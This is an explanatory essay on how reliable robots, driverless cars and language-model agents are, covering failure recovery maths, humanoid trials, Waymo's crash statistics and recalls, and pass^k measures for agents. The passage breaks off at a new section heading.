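Suppose a task has 100 steps and the robot has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a mistake at each. If it always recovers immediately, it averages 0.1 failed steps per run. If it never recovers, a mistake also spoils every later step, and the average rises to about 5. Doubling the length of the task doubles the average for a robot that recovers and roughly quadruples it for one that doesn't.

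*Zetta ζ* (2026) measured how much recovery alone could improve a robot's performance in a simulated kitchen. The researchers left the robot's main model unchanged and had an AI agent write extra code to detect and correct problems. The agent's early repairs were mostly specific to one failure and made little difference. Then it found more general repairs, such as realigning the robot's hand or restoring centred contact with the object. The success rate rose from 82% to 96% for closing a toaster oven door and from 76% to 94% for sliding in a dishwasher rack. These repairs covered many failures because the failures shared a physical cause. The gains may be smaller on real robots, since simulators are worst at reproducing contact.

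Robots cannot undo some of their failures. A chess program that loses can start a new game, but a robot that has tipped a box of screws onto the floor usually needs someone to pick them up.

### When does a robot arm pay for itself?

A warehouse arm that attempts 600 picks an hour and succeeds at 99% of them fails six times an hour. Its output depends on how long each failure stops it, including the wait for someone to arrive.

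The arm makes an attempt every 0.1 minutes. If a fraction q of attempts fail and each failure stops the arm for r minutes, an attempt takes 0.1 + qr minutes on average. The arm therefore completes 60(1 − q)/(0.1 + qr) picks an hour:

| Success rate | Picks an hour with 30-second stoppages | With 2-minute stoppages | With 5-minute stoppages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 360 | 180 | 90 |
| 99% | 566 | 495 | 396 |
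| 99.9% | 596 | 588 | 571 |

Recovering faster from failures can increase a robot's output about as much as making failures ten times rarer. An arm that succeeds on 99% of picks and stops for five minutes after each failure completes 396 picks an hour. Cutting the stoppages to 30 seconds raises that to 566, and making failures ten times rarer instead raises it to 571. Moving the attendant's desk closer to the arm to shorten stoppages may be much cheaper than improving the arm's software.

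If a worker who costs $30 an hour can pick 300 items in that time, each pick costs 10 cents. At that rate, with 99% success and two-minute stoppages, the arm would do $49.50 worth of picking an hour. Its five stoppages would take up ten minutes of a worker's time, which costs $5, leaving $44.50 an hour to pay for the machine, its maintenance and its electricity. If the worker had to stand beside the arm for the whole hour, only $19.50 would be left, which is less than the cost of a single broken item worth $20.

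At a 90% success rate, the arm does $18 worth of picking an hour but needs 40 minutes of a worker's time, which costs $20, so running it would lose money even if the arm itself were free.

Ambi's package sorters already work in postal centres and warehouses. Goldberg says they run by themselves but drop a package a few times an hour, and people then help. In four years, they sorted more than 100 million packages and collected 22 years of robot data. If that means 22 years of running time, each machine sorted about 520 packages an hour. At three drops an hour, it would drop about one package in 170, a success rate slightly above 99%. This is only a rough estimate, because it relies on Goldberg's informal description of his own company's product.

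99% reliability is enough there partly because a dropped package usually survives and the machine stays in one place. Brooks writes that soft shipping packages and suction grippers also developed together, so that robots could pick up the packages faster and more easily.

### Espresso for 13 hours

More general robots are now attempting jobs with much more variety. Physical Intelligence, an American start-up, trains models that take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe how one of these models learns from its own attempts:

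1. People steer the robot through the task to give it a starting level of skill.
2. The robot tries the task by itself. A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and sometimes takes over to correct a mistake.
3. A second network learns to estimate from the camera images how much longer the robot will take to succeed.
4. The researchers use those estimates to label each action according to whether it helped, and retrain the model on the actions and their labels. At work, they set the label to "positive" so that the model produces the helpful kind of action.

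The trained robots made espresso for 13 hours straight, folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption, and assembled boxes that a factory used for packaging. They succeeded around 90% of the time or more on every task except folding varied laundry, which the researchers tested on button-up shirts. On the hardest tasks, practice roughly halved the failure rate and more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour.

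A 13-hour run is better evidence of endurance than of reliability. In the formal tests, the robot had 200 seconds to make a double espresso. If it took that long each time, it would make 234 attempts in 13 hours, and at a 90% success rate about 23 would fail. That could be acceptable in an office where people help themselves, but a café would need someone to watch the robot.

Raising a robot's success rate from 90% to 99% requires halving its failure rate more than three times. For box assembly, each round of practice used 600 attempts by the robot alone and 360 in which a person could step in. People also judged the results and reset the scene between attempts, so practice requires paid labor as well as robot time. Practice works best on a narrow problem. After two rounds of 600 attempts, a robot folded a T-shirt with its collar facing up 97% of the time, but it was always the same orange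 shirt, laid flat in the same position.

In October 2026 Physical Intelligence began letting outside developers train its models for their own machines. *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) shows a wheel loader filling a dump truck at a commercial site with nobody in the cab. The company's partners ran into the kinds of rare problems that make up a long tail, including an inside-out garment, an ingredient that wouldn't stay in a scoop and a part that landed in the wrong position. Most of the robots received their instructions from a model running in a distant data centre, and some had trouble with their network connection, which better training can't fix.

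### Humanoids in factories and homes

Humanoid robots have two arms and usually two legs, so in principle they can work wherever people do. In 2025, robots from the Californian company Figure spent ten months at a BMW factory in South Carolina, where they placed sheet-metal parts for welding. They moved more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours, or roughly one every 50 seconds, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. BMW had to adapt the factory to the robots to some extent, adding safety barriers and partitions and improving 5G coverage.

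Homes vary far more. In September 2026 Figure reported tests of a new model, Helix 2.5, in 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area where the company had collected no data. The robot had to put 13 to 15 toys in a basket, fold towels or make a bed. It had learned these tasks elsewhere, with different objects. According to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026), the robot had a minute per toy and three minutes per towel, and a run counted as a failure if the task was only partly finished or a person stepped in for safety.

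The robot completed 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%, according to Levi in the Kommersant article *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*. These are the company's own figures, and nobody has independently reviewed them, according to Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes*. But 420 attempts provide far more evidence than a video, enough to measure a success rate to within about five percentage points.

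Scoring whole tasks makes the robot look less capable than scoring single movements would. If it tidied all 14 toys in 56% of attempts, and its failures were independent, it handled each toy correctly about 96% of the time. Its owner would still come home to an untidy living room almost half the time, and she would have to check every room because she couldn't tell in advance which ones the robot had finished.

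In Figure's video, the robot took just over five minutes to fold four towels, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Figure新模型来了* (2026). That is nearly 20 times as fast as the Berkeley robot of 2010. The older robot had a better success rate, 50 out of 50, but it had no strict time limit and worked only in the laboratory.

Figure's previous model ran a logistics operation by itself for 200 hours. It relied on data from the place where it would work, as Infobae notes, so the 200 hours covered a much narrower range of conditions than the 30 homes.

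1X is selling a home robot called NEO for $20,000 and plans to start American deliveries in 2026. According to Market Business News, the robot arrives with only basic abilities, and owners can book a remote human expert to supervise harder jobs. This help makes the robot useful sooner, but the company has to pay the expert, and customers have to accept a stranger seeing their home through its cameras.

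### Will robots learn the way language models did?

Many robotics companies expect robots to become as versatile as language models once they can learn from enough recordings of physical work. Goldberg accepts that this will eventually happen but doubts that it will be soon. He estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the material used to train a large vision-language model. Robots need video paired with the movements a robot made, and the largest such collection he knew of in 2025 held about one year's worth. At that rate, gathering a comparable amount would take 100,000 years.

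The comparison probably overstates the gap. Physical Intelligence builds its models on a language model that has learned from text and images, so they don't have to learn what a coffee cup is from robot data alone. Amin and colleagues trained their model on tens of thousands of hours of robot demonstrations, only a few years' worth, and it reached 90% success on several difficult tasks. A small fraction of 100,000 years of data was therefore enough to reach 90% on those tasks. How much data it would take to reach 99% or 99.9% is still unknown, and if rare cases follow a power law, each step will need much more than the last.

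Figure hopes to close the gap with video of people. Its collection, Index, grows by about 35 minutes every second, according to Levi. At that pace, it would reach 100,000 years of video in about 48 years. Goldberg doubts that such video is a good substitute for robot data, because software has trouble recovering exact three-dimensional finger movements from a flat picture.

Figure's experiment in the 30 homes is good evidence that the video helps. The company trained two versions of its model on the same recordings of the three chores. The version first trained on Index succeeded in 56% of attempts, and the version trained from scratch succeeded in 9%. The comparison doesn't show that Index works better than the text and images other companies start from, because the weaker version had no earlier training of any kind.

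Brooks thinks more video won't be enough, because it leaves out touch. He describes an experiment at Umeå University in Sweden in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. When the researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long, although she could see just as well. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors, and engineers have no established way to record and replay what these sensors detect. Speech recognition had an advantage, Brooks argues, because telephone engineers had already worked out which parts of a sound people need to understand it.

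Brooks also explains that towels appear in so many robot videos because folding one needs little force, a hand that only opens and closes, and accuracy of one to three centimetres. Holson suggests harder tests, such as hanging up a dress shirt with one sleeve inside out or cleaning peanut butter off the robot's own hand.

The espresso robot showed that a robot can learn some forceful tasks without a sense of touch, which partly answers Brooks. It pressed down ground coffee and locked the filter holder into the machine, both of which take controlled force, and its only inputs were three cameras and the positions of its joints and grippers. But it had two fixed arms with simple grippers and practised on one kind of machine, while Brooks's argument is about humanoids meant to do any manual job a person can.

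Researchers also disagree about whether the newest models can handle unfamiliar tasks or only repeat something close to their training. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) introduced a single general model to do the work of Physical Intelligence's separately trained specialist models. The model folded T-shirts with 80% success on a type of robot for which the company had collected no folding data, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. Skilled human operators did about as well when they first tried to fold shirts by controlling that robot.

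The same model could load a sweet potato into an air fryer, which Physical Intelligence presented as a new combination of familiar skills. It succeeded 5% of the time by itself and 95% with human guidance, according to Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026). The Decoder found that the training data included a robot arm opening an air fryer and putting a bottle inside, a very similar task. The company admits it has so much training data that it can hardly be sure which tasks are new. The shirts are better evidence for a buyer, because moving a known skill to a different robot saves money even if the skill itself isn't new.

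Forecasts differ just as widely. In March 2025 Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, called capable humanoids a "few-years-away problem", according to Scientific American. In September Brooks wrote that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. Both have a business interest, since Nvidia sells the chips that robot models run on and Brooks's company makes warehouse robots with wheels.

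Results from late 2026 suggest that progress is speeding up. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks robot-control systems by how often one outscores another on the same test. For two years the leader's odds of beating a fixed 2024 model doubled about every five months, but from September to November 2026 they doubled about every five weeks. The two new leaders were general language models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which control robots by writing code. They gained most on precision tasks, where Playground had measured no progress in the previous year. Their robot scores were much higher than their coding scores predicted. Playground suspects their makers trained them specifically for robots, so the gains may not have come from general ability alone.

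On the hardest tasks in one set of tests with real robots, the top language model finished only about one in ten. Each finished task took about 30 minutes and $115 of computing, figures that are high mostly because they include the failed attempts. Playground calculates that if recent progress continues for another year, the model will finish nine in ten, at about three minutes and $12 each. Even after that large improvement, the robot would still fail at one in ten of these tasks, and it would cost $240 an hour to run unless computing gets cheaper.

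## Why did driverless cars take so long, and how dependable are they now?

In 1995 a Mercedes drove itself for about 95% of a trip of more than 1,600 km between Munich and Odense, Denmark. Ernst Dickmanns and his colleagues at the Bundeswehr University in Munich had equipped it with cameras and computers. It overtook other traffic and exceeded 175 km/h on the autobahn, but a safety driver had to step in about once every 9 km on average, which is every four and a half minutes at 120 km/h.

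The same year, two researchers from Carnegie Mellon University travelled 2,849 miles from Pittsburgh to San Diego in a minivan, a trip they called "No Hands Across America". A computer steered 98.2% of the way. The researchers steered the other 50 miles or so and worked the accelerator and brake throughout.

Both percentages are shares of distance, which are a poor measure of safety. A driver who let go of the wheel for 1.8% of every journey would be dangerous.

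### From the desert to public streets

DARPA then held races for vehicles with nobody inside. In 2004 the best of 15 entrants covered just over 7 miles of a 142-mile course in the Mojave Desert. The next year five vehicles completed a 132-mile course. For the 2007 race, DARPA laid out a mock city on a closed air force base, where the driverless vehicles shared the streets with one another and with professional drivers. The streets had no pedestrians, cyclists or working traffic lights. Six of the 11 finalists finished.

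Google began its driverless car project in 2009, and its founders challenged the engineers to have a car complete ten 100-mile routes in California, including Lombard Street in San Francisco and Highway 1, without anyone taking over. The team finished in 2010, but it could retry a route after a failure, so the result showed only that the car could complete each route once. Even if the car had completed all ten on the first attempt, the 3/n rule would have supported only a claim of fewer than three takeovers per 1,000 miles.

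In 2015, a blind man named Steve Mahan rode alone through Austin in one of Google's cars. In 2017 the project, by then a company called Waymo, began testing without anyone in the driver's seat in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix with wide streets and dry weather. It opened a driverless service to the public in the Phoenix area in 2020 (CBS News, *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*, 2025), 25 years after Dickmanns's drive and ten years after Google's 100-mile routes.

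Large-scale service came even later. Waymo gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and more than 500,000 in 2026, when it operated in 15 markets, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*.

### What filled the years

Google's engineers first considered a simpler product, a car that would drive itself on freeways and return control to the driver in difficult situations. Around 2013 they lent test cars to employees for commuting. The employees promised to watch the road, but cameras inside the cars recorded them putting on make-up, using their phones and, in one case, sleeping.

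As the software improves, drivers become less prepared to take over. Dickmanns's safety driver had to act every few minutes, which kept him alert. If a car needs help once in 10,000 miles, an ordinary commuter has to act about once a year, perhaps with two seconds' warning. Google stopped relying on drivers to take over and set out to build a car that could always bring itself to safety. This meant Google could no longer sell a system that handled 99.9% or 99.99% of miles and leave the remaining failures to the customer.

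The car then had to predict what other people would do. At 30 mph it covers 44 feet a second, so it has to choose its speed based on where it expects everyone to be several seconds later. A man at the kerb looking at his phone may be about to cross or may be waiting for a taxi. His decision also depends on whether the car slows down, so a recording of past traffic can't fully show how he would respond to a car running new software.

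No single type of sensor was good enough. Cameras can capture the text on signs but work poorly when facing a low sun. Radar measures speed well and works in fog, but its images are coarse. Lidar, which times the reflections of laser pulses, measures shapes and distances in the dark, but heavy rain scatters the light. Waymo combined all three. A top lidar unit cost about $75,000 in the project's early years, and Waymo said in 2017 that it had cut the cost by 90% by building its own.

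Engineers also made detailed maps of each city's lanes, kerbs and signals. These maps help a car find a traffic light half hidden by a tree. They do not help when a road crew has recently closed a lane, and may mislead the car.

Much of the remaining time went into testing. By early 2020 Waymo had driven 20 million miles on public roads, nearly all with a safety driver, and billions more in simulation.

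Google spent about $1.1 billion on its driverless-car project from 2009 to 2015, according to a filing in a later lawsuit. Waymo has raised about $27 billion since 2020 from its owner, Alphabet, and other investors. General Motors spent more than $10 billion on a competitor, Cruise, before it stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024. Waymo's annual revenue exceeds $350 million but it makes no profit, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation. Without sensors, Waymo's 4,000 or so cars would cost about $230 million at the $57,000 retail price of its Jaguars, which is less than 1% of what the company has raised.

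### Two crashes with different causes

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. Uber's engineers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

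Uber had also added a one-second delay before emergency braking, because false alarms were making the car brake too often, and had switched off Volvo's built-in braking system. The safety driver was supposed to step in when the car didn't brake, but she was looking at her phone. Uber had relied on a person to stay attentive, which Google had found it couldn't trust people to do.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked hard but struck her too. The car stopped, but its software mistook the collision for a side impact, so the car pulled over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

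Pulling over makes sense after a minor scrape, but it is dangerous when a person is under the car. Faster reactions would not have prevented the dragging, because it began after the car had stopped. Cruise left the dragging out of its first report to federal regulators, and California suspended the company's driverless permit within weeks of the crash. Engineers can correct the software after a crash like this, but regulators also need an honest account from the company.

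### How Waymo compares with human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It publishes the percentage by which its crashes fall below a human benchmark and the number of crashes that this represents. Those two figures give the approximate totals:

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
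|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |

An 82% cut is about three-quarters of a nine, and a 95% cut is about 1.3 nines. Both are large improvements on human driving, which was already reliable per mile.

The gains vary with the type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with a benchmark of 404, and 7 with pedestrians, compared with 93. But it had 88 rear-end injury crashes, only 48% below the benchmark. That count includes crashes in which someone else hit the Waymo from behind, which its software can do less to prevent.

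Waymo's researchers calculate the benchmark in several steps:

1. They take police records of crashes in the counties where the cars operate, and official estimates of how far people drove there. They count only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways.
2. They count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. A police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles on average, so comparing human crashes per mile with Waymo vehicles in crashes per mile would make Waymo look nearly twice as bad as it is.
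3. They give more weight to the parts of each county where Waymo drives most. These tend to be dense areas where people crash more often.
4. For injury crashes, they assume that people failed to report 32% to the police, and raise the human rate to match.

The fourth step adjusts the benchmark in Waymo's favor. Without that adjustment, the benchmark would predict about 700 injury crashes instead of 1,024, and the reduction would still be about 74%. Waymo makes no such adjustment for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments.

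The benchmark covers all drivers in the area, including drunk, tired and distracted ones and those in old cars without modern safety equipment. A careful driver in a new car would be harder to beat. In a study of insurance claims with the reinsurer Swiss Re, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims over 25 million miles than the general population of vehicles and 90% fewer than vehicles from 2018 to 2021, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference. The study did not separate out sober, attentive drivers.

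Other critics want more independent evaluation because much of the data comes from Waymo or its research partners, according to Quartz's summary of a Los Angeles Times report. Outsiders can check some of the data, since Waymo must report its crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, and publishes the list of cases behind its totals. Several of the studies have also passed peer review. But the results combine many versions of the software and come from cities with little or no snow.

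Empty cars complicate the comparison too, because they have nobody inside to injure. Hatlestad (2026), a climate campaigner, writes in the opinion article *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure* that nearly half of the 121 million miles Waymo drove in California over 18 months had no passenger. Waymo answers that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with airbag deployment fell by the same 82%. If half of all its miles were empty, its injury crashes would come to about 1.3 per million miles with a passenger, still well below the benchmark of 3.8 per million miles. Taxis with human drivers also travel without passengers between fares, but nobody has a comparable crash rate for them.

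Raw crash counts can make Waymo look much worse because they don't account for how far its cars drive. Its vehicles were involved in 536 of the 572 driverless-car crashes that California recorded in 2026 up to 19 November, according to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026), but Waymo also runs by far the largest driverless service in the state. In 41% of the Waymo crashes reported to NHTSA, excluding those involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, the impact changed the vehicles' speed by less than 1 mph. Crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025, but the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that the crash rate per mile was falling.

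### What 271 million miles show about deaths

A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Waymo's total is close to that, but at least two people have died in crashes involving its cars. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco ran into vehicles waiting at a light, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. In September 2025 a motorcyclist in Tempe hit the back of a Waymo, and another vehicle then struck him. Other drivers appear to have caused both crashes, but the human death rate includes deaths regardless of fault, so Waymo's must too.

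At the American average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have about three deaths over the same distance. If Waymo had two, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from less than a tenth to more than twice the average. The comparison is also rough because the national figure includes freeways and country roads. Waymo does not report deaths separately because, it says, it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically meaningful result.

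The serious-injury figures are encouraging, since deaths would usually fall with serious injuries. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But because human drivers had caused these crashes, the test could not include fatal crashes that only a driverless car would cause, such as one that began like the Cruise dragging.

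### Failures that remained in late 2026

NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week in 2025, and that weekly mileage had doubled by February 2026. A situation that arises once in 10 million miles therefore went from coming up about every five weeks to about every two and a half weeks. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that the company's cars kept encountering new situations as it expanded.

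#### The San Francisco blackout

In December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to more than 137,000 customers in San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dead signal as a stop where drivers take turns, but GSMinfo reports that many stopped and stayed there. The cars sent requests for help to remote workers, but too many requests came in at once. Waymo's vehicles stopped for two minutes or more nearly 1,600 times that day, and one held up an ambulance for 40 minutes. People had to clear about 60 of the vehicles from the roads by hand.

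A remote support team that is large enough for normal days can be too small during a blackout. Suppose 70 workers each take one minute to answer a question. They can handle 20 cars that ask at once, but if 800 ask, the last one waits more than 11 minutes. More staff would shorten the queue, and so would software that let cars cross intersections without asking when the traffic lights are out.

#### Flooded roads

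In 2026 floodwater washed a Waymo off a road in San Antonio. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which the company filed with NHTSA, explains that on faster roads a car might detect a lane too flooded to cross and slow down without stopping. Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles in May and issued a software update. A recall of this kind usually means sending new software over the air, not returning the cars to a workshop.

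Another Waymo later drove into a flooded street in Atlanta. By October, Waymo said it had fixed the problem, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026). When heavy rain reached San Francisco in November, several Waymos stopped at flooded intersections and blocked them, and the company paused its service in the city, as Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports. Stopping is safer than driving into deep water, but a car that stops for every large puddle can't offer a taxi service in a wet winter, so the software has to judge how deep the water is without seeing the road beneath it.

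#### School buses

American drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation of why its cars sometimes stopped and then drove on too early. The company had earlier added a feature to keep its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 it changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. As a result, the software sometimes calculated that a stopped car was in the bus's way, and the older feature made the car drive on.

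Each part had a reasonable purpose, and the old feature had not caused this behaviour before the update. Michigan Public (2025) reported on a letter from the school district, which said that in one case in Austin a Waymo passed a bus while a student was still in the road. Waymo installed a correction in all its cars by 17 November 2025 and the next month filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. It reported no collisions from the fault.

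The violations continued, and in November 2026 NHTSA began to investigate whether the repair had worked. It noted that most of the reported incidents came after the repair, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. The repair may still have helped, because the fault was on the road for only about two months before it, compared with about nine school months since, with roughly twice as many miles a week. Even if the repair had prevented 80% of incidents per mile, most of the total would still have come afterwards. But since violations continued after the update was complete, the repair missed at least one cause.

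#### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones. The company restricted freeway driving until it had made changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. The software may have failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding some other hazard, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

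Waymo stopped freeway service, recalled 3,871 vehicles and updated the software, then began returning to freeways on 25 June. Its cars entered closed lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November, and three more times on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction zone near Burlingame, California. The next day, a Waymo in San Francisco tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing all the traffic behind them.

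On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned driverless Waymos from the state's freeways as "an imminent hazard to public safety". *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the company then suspended freeway rides everywhere but continued tests with people behind the wheel. On 19 November Waymo filed a new recall covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. By 30 November it still had no permanent remedy beyond keeping them off freeways. The company reported no collisions or injuries from the incidents involving closed lanes.

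#### Officers' hand signals

On the same day, Waymo filed a second recall, this one after a collision on 8 May. An officer directing traffic by hand had signalled a Waymo to stop, and it did. Passing traffic then hid the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the car drove into the path of another vehicle, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026). A human driver would normally assume the officer was still there and the order still applied. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November.

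### Safer than average, worse than a novice

Even a learner knows that cones across a lane mean "keep out". A driverless fleet can handle closed lanes worse than a learner and still be much safer than human drivers overall, because closed lanes are a tiny part of driving.

Suppose a driverless car meets a confusing lane closure once every 100,000 miles and enters the closed lane one time in ten, while a novice driver does so one time in 1,000. If one in 100 of these mistakes injures someone, the car would cause 0.01 injury crashes per million miles this way. Those crashes would add only about 1.5% to Waymo's total of 0.67 per million miles, too little to notice among ordinary crashes, even though the car would be 100 times worse than the novice at handling closed lanes.

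Waymo gets most of its advantage in situations that arise constantly, because its software doesn't get drunk, speed or look at a phone, and it watches every direction at once. A novice driver has the advantage of understanding the world in general, including why men in orange jackets might be standing on a freeway. A driver who understands the purpose of a rule can also usually tell when it no longer applies. Hogan points out in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that police sometimes need drivers to ignore the posted rules and follow instructions instead.

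An average also doesn't show who gets hurt. If 100 fewer passengers are injured at intersections but two more road workers are hit, the streets are safer overall but more dangerous for road workers. California's regulator therefore had grounds to ban freeway driving regardless of the overall crash rate. Waymo's published comparison doesn't cover freeways, and it can't measure the harm done when a car delays an ambulance without hitting it.

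Failures also come in groups because the cars run the same software. In May, seven Waymos drove through the cones at a badly marked closure, where seven human drivers would probably have made several different choices. The shared software also means that one good update can correct every car.

### What the remote workers do

Waymo's chief safety officer told a Senate hearing in February 2026 that some of the remote workers who respond to queries from its cars are in the Philippines. They must hold driving licences, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo admits its robotaxis call Filipino ‘response agents’ for help* (2026).

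The NTSB investigated a mistake that a remote worker made on 12 January 2026. A Waymo in Austin had stopped for a school bus and sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car then passed the bus, whose stop arms were still out. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, so human drivers at the scene made the same mistake.

The car would have been safer if it had stayed stopped. Waymo could have programmed it to do that when its sensors and the worker disagreed, but then a car could stay stuck behind a parked bus whose lights it had misread.

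Remote workers also deal with the aftermath of crashes. On 23 January a Waymo travelling at 17 mph near a school in Santa Monica, California, braked but hit a child, who had minor injuries. A remote worker called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

Police and firefighters do some of this work, though the companies don't pay them. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, told Fast Company that each stall takes about 20 minutes to resolve on average. Officers in Austin have learned to knock on the window of an empty Waymo so that it calls for support. San Francisco now keeps the cars out of the areas around large events. This narrower operating domain reduces the demands on both the software and the people who would have to rescue the cars.

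### Tesla and Baidu

Tesla started its taxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat, and later began offering rides with no employee in the car. By November 2026 it had more than 1,500 automated vehicles registered in Texas, up from 42 in May, according to Texas Public Radio. It offers driverless rides only in Texas and Florida. Registrations show how many cars Tesla may use, but not how many are on the road or how far they drive.

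Tesla claims on its website that its driverless taxis have caused no injuries. The word "caused" could exclude injury crashes that Tesla blames on others, while Waymo's 183 injury crashes include those that were someone else's fault. The claim also can't be assessed without knowing how many miles the taxis have driven. Under the human benchmark used for Waymo, Tesla's taxis would have to drive about 800,000 miles without an injury crash to show that they were no worse than human drivers, and about 4.5 million to show that they matched Waymo.

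Federal crash reports don't settle how dependable Tesla's taxis are. By early 2026 Tesla had reported more than a dozen crashes involving its Austin taxis, but it had withheld descriptions of what happened, and the reports don't include miles driven. NHTSA opened an investigation of Tesla's new Cybercab, a car built as a taxi, one day after its launch in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times.

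In China, Baidu's Apollo Go was giving about 250,000 driverless rides a week by October 2025, roughly half of Waymo's number in 2026. Chinese regulators publish no crash-by-crash record like NHTSA's, so the safety figures come from the company. Baidu has reported one airbag deployment for roughly every 10 million km, or about 0.16 per million miles. Waymo's rate is 0.05 counting only airbags in its own cars and 0.29 counting those in any vehicle involved. Nobody can tell which service is safer without knowing which of these Baidu counted and how often human drivers crash on the same Chinese streets.

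Apollo Go has had trouble with construction sites too. In August 2025, one of its cars in Chongqing drove into a deep construction pit while carrying a passenger, who escaped without serious injury.

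## Do language-model agents succeed every time, or only sometimes?

Most software does the same thing whenever it gets the same input. A language-model agent, which uses software tools such as a web browser or a booking system, may not, because a language model usually picks each word partly at random. An airline's agent could approve a refund for one customer and refuse it to another with the same kind of ticket. An average success rate doesn't show how often that happens.

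### Two agents with the same average

Suppose two agents book trips, and each succeeds 90% of the time. The erratic agent has a 90% chance of success on any trip. The steady agent always books nine out of ten kinds of trip correctly and always fails on the tenth, such as trips with a dog.

Researchers measure how consistently an agent succeeds by running each task several times. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent has a chance p of success on a task and its attempts are independent, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. The agent's score on each measure is the average over all tasks.

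| | Erratic agent | Steady agent |
|---|---|---|
| Success on one attempt | 90% | 90% |
| pass@8 | over 99.99% | 90% |
| pass^8 | 43% | 90% |

The erratic agent has less than a 50% chance of completing eight weekly bookings without a mistake. But if a program can check each booking before it goes through, the agent can try again, and at least one of three attempts will succeed 99.9% of the time. Retrying doesn't help the steady agent, but its owner can send every customer with a dog to a human clerk and rely on the agent for everyone else.

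Real agents fall between these extremes. An agent that succeeds on 90% of attempts could have a pass^8 anywhere from 43% to 90%, so pass^8 has to be measured separately. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026), which tests agents at Chinese chess, shows how to measure pass^k with a few runs. It takes all possible groups of k runs from an agent's results and calculates the share in which every run succeeded. If an agent succeeds in two of three runs, only one of the three possible pairs contains two successes, so pass^2 is one third. Every pair contains at least one success, so pass@2 is 100%.

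Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024 with τ-bench, a test in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop. The agent succeeds only if the company's database ends up in the right state. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) reports that in early results, agents with a 60% success rate on single attempts could drop to 25% when they had to succeed repeatedly. Developers have long since replaced those models.

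### The newest agents on repeated runs

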